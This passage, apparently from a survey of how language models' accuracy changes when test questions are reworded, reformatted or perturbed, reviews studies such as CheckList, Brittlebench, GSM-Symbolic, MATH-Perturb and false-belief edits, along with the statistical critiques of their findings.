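with the sum running over all possible backgrounds. The right answer for a given question in a given country, *p*(*y* | *x*, *b*), is the same as before. What has changed is *p*(*b* | *x*), or how often people ask this question in each country. A change in background can therefore look like a change of rule to a system that has only the words. A system with background-dependent competence would use whatever clues the text contains to work out *b*.

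These definitions are hard to apply to language models because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. They often have to assume that a test differs from the training text, a case the 2022 review puts in a separate category called "assumed shift". Altering individual questions avoids part of this difficulty, because the experimenter knows what changed between versions.

### When the answer should stay and when it should change

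Until about 2020, researchers mostly tested a model on questions held back from the collection it had trained on, where its shortcuts usually still worked. Two papers from that year popularised altering the test questions instead, and they emphasised opposite demands on the model.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed their method, CheckList, from software testing. In an invariance test, the experimenter makes a change that should not affect the answer. For example, a program that judges whether a tweet is positive or negative should give the same verdict whether a customer asks an airline to fly to Cuba or to Canada. In a directional test, the change should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the program rate it as more positive. Both tests only compare the program's verdicts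 before and after the change, so nobody has to label the tweets first.

Changing the place name changed the verdicts of commercial programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 7.0%, 14.8% and 20.8% of cases. After an added insult, Google's program rated the tweet noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time and Microsoft's 0.8%. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models that judged whether two questions had the same meaning. Both were about 91% accurate on the usual test, but one of them, BERT, failed on 98% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" It still called them duplicates, although replacing "after" with "before" should have changed its answer.

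Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to some of the questions in ten existing test collections, usually to reverse the right answer. They called each original and its edited versions a contrast set. In one example, the original passage says that Tom is "now a dissolute alcoholic", and the model has to judge whether he is likely to drink every other night. In the edited passage, he keeps very healthy habits. Neither version states how often he drinks, so answering requires some background knowledge about alcoholics.

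A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right, which extends paired scoring to larger groups. On the collection that includes Tom, the model's score fell from 38% on the original questions to 14% on the edited ones, and it passed 8% of the sets. It did better on film reviews, where it scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited ones, and passed 77.8% of the sets.

The researchers also answered questions from four of the collections, skipping any edits they had written. Their accuracy on film reviews hardly changed (94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after), so the edits had not made the reviews harder for people. On a reading test about who or what a passage refers to, their accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.4% and the model's fell from 70.5% to 55.4%, so some of the model's loss may be due to the edited questions being harder. The human sample was small and expert,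 but many later studies of brittleness have no human comparison.

Gardner and colleagues caution that failing a contrast set shows that a model lacks the intended ability, but passing doesn't prove that the model has it, since no set covers every relevant edit. A model can also pass invariance tests without understanding the questions. A program that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question passes them all, because rewording a question never changes the program's answer.

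### The layout of the prompt

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested changes that affect only a prompt's layout. Labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" may be in capitals or lower case, a colon or a dash may follow each label, and a space or a new line may separate the parts. The researchers wrote rules that generate such formats and determine which are equivalent. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt.

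The spread is a model's accuracy with its best format minus its accuracy with its worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, but on one task LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a spread of 76 points. Using larger models, adding worked examples or training models to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread. The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another format.

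Sclar and colleagues estimated the spread with little compute by using an algorithm that searches for the best and worst formats. Unlike an attacker's search for failures, this search covers only formats that an ordinary user might choose.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. One common method compares the probabilities a model gives to the permitted answers instead of letting it reply freely. Sclar and colleagues mostly used a version of this method. Another method looks for an exact string in the reply. Both can mark a model wrong when a sensible reader would accept its own reply as correct.

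Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 differently worded prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with the old scoring to 0.005 with the new. (The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for the new scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, but 0.017 would fit.) The rankings of four open-weight models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

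That was the most favourable case. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The older figures probably exaggerate how brittle the models were, but better scoring did not remove the brittleness everywhere.

### What each measure misses

A made-up example shows how the usual measures differ. A model answers four questions, each asked in three wordings with the same right answer, and scores 1 for each correct answer.

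| Question | Original wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The next table gives four measures for this model and for a second model, which differs only in getting question D right in the third wording instead of the original.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result | If D scores 0, 0, 1 |
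|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | Original accuracy minus average accuracy on the other wordings | 37.5 points | 0 |
| Worst case | Accuracy on the worst wording | 25% | 50% |
| Spread | Best wording minus worst wording | 50 points | 0 |
| Flip rate | Share of questions whose score differs between wordings | 50% | 50% |

The second model gets two questions right in every wording, so its average drop and spread are zero. But half of its answers still change from right to wrong or back, and only the flip rate shows this. Hua and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. When people checked 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, only 73% got the same verdict with all 12 templates. Average accuracy was stable partly because gains on some questions offset losses on others. These changes matter to someone who needs a right answer to one question, though they may not matter to a developer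 choosing between models.

Worst-case accuracy and spread depend heavily on how many wordings the researchers try, since each additional wording can only make them worse or leave them unchanged. Testing ten formats therefore gives a lower bound on brittleness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with its worst prompt. Such a figure is useful for judging how badly a model can perform, but it doesn't describe the typical user's experience.

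Measuring a change in ranking requires a second model. One that gets two of the four questions right in every wording ranks below the first model on the original wording, ties with it on the second and ranks above it on the third. Rankings matter to people who choose models from published league tables, but they can change when two models' scores are nearly equal, or stay the same while every model gets much worse.

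### Splitting the variance

A model's scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate this from the effect of wording. Their method starts with *Y*ᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in wording *j* and 0 otherwise. If *m*ᵢ is the model's average score on question *i* over all wordings, and *μ* is its average over everything, then

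*Y*ᵢⱼ − *μ* = (*m*ᵢ − *μ*) + (*Y*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over all questions and wordings gives the total variance on the left. On the right, the cross term disappears, because the deviations from a question's own average add up to zero. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance within question *i* is *m*ᵢ(1 − *m*ᵢ). This leaves

total variance = average of (*m*ᵢ − *μ*)² + average of *m*ᵢ(1 − *m*ᵢ).

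The first average measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and the second measures how much its score on the same question changes with the wording.

In the example, six of the 12 answers are right, so *μ* is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The averages for questions A to D are 1, 0, 2/3 and 1/3.

- Between questions, the variance is (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/36 + 1/36) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.139.
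- Within questions, it is (0 + 0 + 2/9 + 2/9) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.111.

The two parts add up to 0.25. The brittleness score is the within-question share of that total, here 0.111 ÷ 0.25, or about 44%. Moving the right answer on question D to another wording leaves this share unchanged, so the score reflects flips that the average drop does not. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up each part across the benchmarks before dividing.

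A question scored 1, 1, 0 across three wordings is ambiguous. The third wording may have caused the error, or the model may get the question right two times in three however it is worded. Distinguishing these requires running each wording several times, which adds a third part to the total variance for differences between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so their wording share includes any run-to-run variation and is an upper bound. For Claude Opus 4.5, they used a setting that makes the choice of token nearly deterministic, which should keep the overestimate small.

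A high share also doesn't mean that a model loses much accuracy. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in all three wordings and the other two right in two wordings out of three. Its accuracy is over 99%, but about two-thirds of the small variance in its results lies within questions. With 15 wordings, a model that guesses every answer at random has an expected share of about 93%, because hardly any of its variation comes from differences between questions.

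In Brittlebench, wording accounted for more than half of the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level questions). Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models now know enough that wording is the main remaining difference. This is plausible for MMLU, but the weaker models may be guessing on GPQA.

### The Brittlebench results

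The October 2026 version of Brittlebench applies 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks, in four groups:

- **Word-level changes** include typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- **Padding** puts quotation marks, spaces or new lines around the prompt.
- **Added context** gives the model a persona, an emotional remark or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases** reword the question, with GPT-4o doing the rewording.

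The main test runs eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Language models and people checked samples of the altered questions. For the four riskiest word-level changes, a model judged that 2,395 of 2,400 questions still contained everything needed to reach the original answer.

The table gives results for four of the models. For each group, Romanou and colleagues report only the change that caused the largest drop, and their headline figure is the average of these four drops. The last column is the plain average of all 15 drops, calculated from their detailed results. All drops are in percentage points.

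| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Headline drop | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

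The headline drop is closer to a worst case than to the drop from a typical change. Llama 3.1 8B seems more than twice as brittle as GPT-5 by the headline drop, but almost equally brittle by the plain average. Taking the largest of several drops also makes models look more brittle by chance, since one of six noisy results is likely to be bad even if none of the changes has any effect.

Most of Llama's headline drop comes from two changes. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Guessing would get roughly a quarter of such questions right, so the model probably often failed to answer in the only form the scoring program accepted, an option letter inside a particular tag. That is a failure to follow instructions, but it shows little about whether the model knew the answer. Hua and colleagues' criticism of rigid scoring applies here too.

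GPT-5's results are also odd because ten of the 15 changes each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. One of these changes, putting spaces around punctuation marks, lowered none of the other seven models' scores by more than 1.1 points. GPT-5 may be unusually sensitive to such changes when it reasons very little. But such similar drops could also mean that its run on the original questions happened to go well, or that something else about that run was different. Repeated runs would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

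The changes that hurt most models' performance are not trivial for human readers either. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and the spacing test inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Human checkers confirmed that the information was still there, but nobody measured how many more mistakes people make when they answer such questions. Paraphrases, which are closer to how users actually reword questions, lowered most models' scores by about a point or less and raised the scores of two Llama models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase written by one language model may be easier for another to process, so human paraphrases could lower scores more.

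A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models, which exclude GPT-5 and Claude, in 63% of cases. That figure counts even the smallest change of order, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original. The average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, little worse than one such swap, but only 0.63 after padding the prompt with new lines.

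The largest losses were on HumanEval, where a model has to write a program. Word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. When the prompt contained split words, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, and the program failed although its logic was intact. A competent programmer would have corrected the word automatically. This failure fully meets the definition of brittleness, but what the models failed to do was recognise which features of the prompt to carry over, and their programming may have been sound.

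### Whether written-out reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 was less brittle when it wrote out its reasoning. They used the three word-level changes that did the most damage. Without written reasoning, average accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38. Reasoning thus made the model more accurate on both versions but removed only about 15% of the loss. (The paper gives 17%, which is the improvement divided by the smaller drop instead of the larger one.)

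These drops are about half the 5.1-point average drop from the same three changes in the main results. The reasoning analysis left out questions where the program could not extract an answer, so unreadable replies may account for part of the difference. The analysis may also weight the benchmarks differently.

The altered questions also seem to have affected the reasoning itself. GPT-5, as judge, rated the written steps slightly lower in quality when the question contained errors, and lower-rated steps more often led to wrong answers. This fits the idea that reasoning helps only if the model can first work out the original question. However, the judge had the correct answer and may have rated steps lower because they led to a different one.

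The benefit of reasoning doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score how well a recorded series of actions carries out an instruction, and it paraphrases the instruction while keeping the recording the same. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to the paraphrases but made the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model more sensitive. Larger models within a family also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones.

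## Small changes to problems a model can solve

School mathematics is convenient for testing brittleness because an experimenter can change a problem and still know the right answer. Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a 2021 collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Changing the names and numbers in these problems used to lower many models' scores, but it has almost no effect on stronger models. Smaller losses persist when an edit makes the usual method fail, or when the model receives a partial solution that contains a mistake or an unexpected unit.

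### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names, objects and numbers can vary, within limits that keep the answer a whole number. Filling in each template 50 times produced 50 test sets of 100 problems, which needed the same steps as the originals. The paper tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

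Most models did worse on the new problems. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. OpenAI's models declined little or not at all. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and of the early reasoning models, o1-mini went from 93.0% to 94.5% and o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless proposed that language models in general match problems to solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally.

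Some of the published scores look wrong. In five cases, the basic version of a model and the version trained to follow instructions have identical averages on the new problems. Both versions of Llama 3 8B average 74.6%, for example, although the basic version scored 61% on the originals and the other scored 74%. A copying error seems more likely than the basic version improving by almost 14 points when the problems changed.

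### The statistical objections

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it noteworthy that a model's score varied from one test set to another, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in 2025, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, that anyone who sometimes slips in arithmetic will show such variation. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of

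√(*p*(1 − *p*)/100).

For Gemma 2 9B, with *p* = 0.791, this simple model predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues report 3.0, so the spread is not a sign of unusual fragility. The scores varied less than predicted, probably because Gemma solves the easy templates nearly every time.

The new problems may also have been harder. One template comes from a problem in which a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 14 balls, but the template allows only answers from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, then estimated how often they would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers near the original ones and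 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total loss of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, however, the difference was only 0.8 points. Harder arithmetic might therefore explain some models' losses, but one template is not enough to determine how much of them it explains.

Finally, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for statistical significance as if a model's score on the 100 original problems were exact. A score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. Mirzadeh's team acknowledges in an appendix that their results are not significant on Ivanova's assumptions. But the test Ivanova's team recommends is too strict, because it treats the two sets of problems as unrelated when each new problem has a counterpart among the originals.

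Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a method that takes the pairing into account. They reran 20 of the open-weight models and fitted the equation

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × new + *u*ₜ,

where "new" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version of it, and *u*ₜ stands for how hard template *t* is for the model. The number *b* then measures the effect of the change itself. It differed reliably from zero in only 8 of the 20 models.

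They also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. To correct for this, they added a term to the equation, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a problem. For the toy problem's numbers (31, 8, 9 and 62), the sum is 5.1, and each extra digit adds about 1. With this correction, the change had no significant effect in four of the remaining eight models.

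One hundred templates are too few to detect small losses, so a model without a significant loss may still have lost some accuracy. The losses seem to have had several causes. Phi-2's loss disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. Gemma 2 9B lost accuracy only when the prompt included the standard worked examples, and Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent.

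### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues got far larger drops by adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have?

Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis. The five small ones still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted those five from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

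With such clauses, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. The better models' scores did not recover when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause.

Dismissing the clause takes background knowledge, since the problem does not state that a small kiwi counts. But people also seldom mention five small kiwis for no reason, and a pupil who knows this might well suspect that the teacher wants them left out. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the problems to pupils. Other clauses are less ambiguous. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

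*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with extra clauses had not been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. These lowered scores by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 problems. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra information mattered.

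Some of the rejected clauses support this conclusion. In one, a review later changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which would alter his total. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause about what an item had cost in last month's sale, and one about how much a bag used to hold last season. A competent person would ignore both, just as they would ignore last year's prices in Liam's problem. A clause that confuses one language model is likely to confuse others, so using a model to choose the clauses probably removed many fair but difficult problems along with the flawed ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, it kept 36% of the problems rather than 12%, and the losses still disappeared, but the same objection applies to it.

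Settling how much of the effect is a fault in the models would require people to judge the clauses and solve the problems. The repeat does show that adding just any superfluous number is no longer enough to make strong models answer wrongly. Irrelevant clauses also hardly affected the models' choices in CORE-100.

### When the usual method stops working

A model could handle every change of names and numbers by memorizing a procedure for each type of problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stop using a procedure when it no longer applies. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, changing as little of the text as they could. One edit changes the answer but leaves the original method valid, while the other makes the original method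 fail.

In one of the problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people. Ten of these are runs of three neighbours, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is now to find the probability that the second presenter was a neighbour of both the first and the third. The three must still sit in a row, but with the second presenter in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people could be in the middle, and their two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices succeed and the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

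Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three had to sit in a row, but then did not account for the order and answered 1/12. It solved the edited problem in half of 20 attempts, and this mistake made up 30% of its failures.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Method still works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
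| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The drop in the last column does not prove that the models were following remembered procedures. The students deliberately made those problems harder, so anyone would do worse on them, and nobody measured how much worse people do. The models' mistakes are better evidence. If a problem is too hard for a model, its mistakes should vary. If it has memorised an answer, it should repeat that answer. If it has memorised a procedure, it should carry out the old steps competently on a problem they do not fit, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

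Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation of this kind. The sample is so small that the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds. They found hardly any plain recitation of old solutions. When they put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all the models improved on the edits that keep the solution method. On the edits that break the method, the example helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

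Dreyfus predicted that networks trained on examples would have this difficulty. The two reasoning models in the table lost about 15 points, while the other three lost 26 to 28, so the weakness was smaller in stronger models but still large. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### The transparent bag

The round-table problem states its new condition outright, but in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made edits whose effect depends more on everyday background. He started from false-belief stories, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. When she reads the label, she will believe the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, usually got this right.

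Ullman then made the bag of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, and people trust their eyes over a label, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam could not read, and when she had filled the bag herself. Making the bag transparent reverses the correct answer, whereas changing its colour would not. Telling which changes matter requires knowing how people learn things by seeing and reading, so the edits apply the behavioural criterion for background-dependent competence.

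GPT-4 did much better on edits of this type. For a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski wrote 40 false-belief tasks, each with eight versions. In some versions the character's belief was false, and in others a small change made it true, for example by having the character look inside the container. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions right. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%. GPT-4 therefore usually changed its answer when it should have, but not reliably. Ullman's own stories have been online since 2023, so a newer model that gets the transparent bag right may have memorized the story from its training data.

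### Old questions and fresh ones

Contamination can also make a model look brittle. If a model has memorized the answers to the original problems, its score will fall when the numbers change, even if it handles such changes well on problems outside its training data. The made-up scores below show how new problems can help distinguish contamination from brittleness.

| | Old problems | Old problems, altered | Fresh problems | Fresh problems, altered |
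|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Brittle model | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

GSM-Symbolic compares only the first two columns, in which these models are identical. The drop from old problems to fresh ones measures contamination if the two sets are equally hard, and the drop when the fresh problems are altered measures brittleness.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write over a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched this new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on how often people solve the problems, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that GSM1k was not public, which kept it out of training data. In the revised version of the study, accuracy was up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did consistently worse on GSM1k, while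 the leading models showed little difference. The drop also tended to be larger in models that gave the text of GSM8K problems a higher probability, which suggests that their training data included GSM8K problems.

Contamination therefore probably caused some of the losses in GSM-Symbolic, especially for Phi and Mistral models. GSM1k cannot measure the remaining brittleness, because it has no altered versions of its new problems. CORE-100 came closer to a full test for hidden constraints, because both versions of every scenario were written for it.

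*MATH-Perturb* reports a clear case of a model that had memorised old problems. Huang and colleagues took problems from both the training and test sets of the MATH collection and edited them so that the same solution method still worked. MetaMath-13B, an open-weight model for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. On the edited versions, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so nearly all of its advantage on the training problems had come from having seen them.

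o1-mini showed no such pattern. It solved 93.9% of the original training problems and 94.8% of the test problems, and edits that kept the method made almost no difference. Edits that broke the method lowered its score to 79.3% on the training problems and 77.4% on the test problems. Memory of particular problems cannot easily explain this loss, though the test problems had also been public for years. Memorized methods could still explain it, because a model can learn a standard method from thousands of other problems.

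### Reworded problems in three small models

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reworded problems without changing the numbers or the calculation. They replaced the characters' names in 341 GSM8K problems, and in another 336 they rewrote numbers in an equivalent form, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights and counted an answer as flipped if the model solved the original problem but not the reworded one.

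| Model | All problems | New names | Rewritten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are suspiciously high. They appear to be shares of all the problems, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the last column. On GSM8K, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured only 39.7% for the version before the one tested here and 56.2% for the version after it. Llama 3 8B can have solved at most 66.5% of the reworded problems, yet it averaged 74.6% in GSM-Symbolic on problems with both new names and new numbers. Different prompts may be responsible. Han and colleagues required the answer to follow a particular marker, so some of the flips may be answers in the wrong place, the kind of scoring problem that Hua and colleagues found elsewhere.

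Han and colleagues also looked for the source of the flips inside the models, which process text through a stack of 28 to 32 layers. After each layer, researchers can estimate which token the model would choose if it stopped there. For each pair of problems, Han and colleagues found the earliest layer at which this choice differed between the original and the reworded problem. The difference arose about two layers earlier on average in pairs where the answer flipped than in the other pairs (layer 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral-7B, for example).

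They then took 60 flipped problems per model and, one layer at a time, copied the model's internal activity on the original problem into its run on the reworded one, at the points where the two texts differed. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama 3 8B, but in only three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The same failure can therefore have different causes in different models. In Llama, the effect of the rewording seems to pass through a few places where a researcher can correct it, while in the other two it seems to be spread more widely.

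Switching off part of a single layer also restored the right answer in at least a third of the flipped problems in each model. Since there were around 30 layers to try, this may mean only that the models had come close to the right answer on many of these problems. The best method for a lasting repair fixed only 12.2% of the flips in Llama and 5.2% in Mistral. The experiments did not include larger models, so they cannot show whether stronger ones have the same internal weaknesses.

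### Mistakes in the working

An early mistake in a reasoning model's written steps can make all the later ones wrong. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this by giving 13 models GSM8K problems, each with the beginning of a solution to complete. They altered these beginnings in five ways and tried each alteration on 100 problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a correct beginning.

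| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed unit | False claim | Missing steps | Irrelevant remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18.0 | −8.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

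In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more from a friend and then gives away half of the total. The altered working has 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, without mentioning the mistake. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo, redid the calculation and got the right answer.

Wrong calculations lowered small models' accuracy far more than any other change did, and this effect shrank most in larger models. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that the share of accuracy a model keeps rises by about 0.19 with each tenfold increase in size. This estimate is rough because the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their models' sizes, so the researchers had to guess them. GPT-5.2's loss of 7 points is probably not due to chance. If none of its answers changed from wrong to right, seven changing from right to wrong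 by chance would be about as likely as a coin landing heads seven times in a row.

For the "false claim", the researchers left the correct calculation in place and added that the problem's author believed something absurd, for example that three-quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. This almost never affected the larger models' answers. Irrelevant remarks, such as a character's favourite number, did not affect them either, which is further evidence that padding alone no longer causes these models to make mistakes.

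Changing the units was the only alteration that lowered the accuracy of all 13 models. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the model is asked for his total hours. The altered working correctly gives the total as 14,400 seconds, which the model has to convert back into 4 hours. But Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the problems ask only something like "How long will it take?" without naming a unit, so a correct answer in seconds can be marked wrong. The score on those problems partly depends on knowing that people want the length of a long job in hours.

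## Unfamiliar tasks and settings

The mathematics problems with new numbers or extra clauses were still school mathematics, which every large model has trained on extensively. Unfamiliar tasks should reveal more about what a model can work out for itself. But it is hard to know which tasks are unfamiliar to a model trained on trillions of words, especially when its developer keeps the training text secret.

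### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means making predictions about cases that the training data cover well, while extrapolation means making predictions about cases for which there is little or no such data. A program trained on the prices of flats between 40 and 150 square metres interpolates when it prices a flat of 90 square metres and extrapolates when it prices a castle. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that language models mostly succeed at interpolation but do not extrapolate reliably.

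Floor area gives some idea of how far a new flat lies from the old ones, but texts have no such obvious scale. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) offers a general definition of the uncertainty about new texts. It is how badly any model of a given type that fits the training data perfectly can do on a text within a distance *δ* of that data. This uncertainty is zero at *δ* = 0 and increases with *δ*. The definition is close to Dreyfus's objection that networks can agree on every training case and still differ on new ones. But it leaves his main question open, since somebody has to choose how to measure the distance.

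A task can go beyond the training data in at least two directions, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls depth and breadth. It does so in depth if it needs more steps than any problem in training, and in breadth if it needs the same steps in a new setting, as when a model that learned to count animals in zoos has to count teachers in schools.

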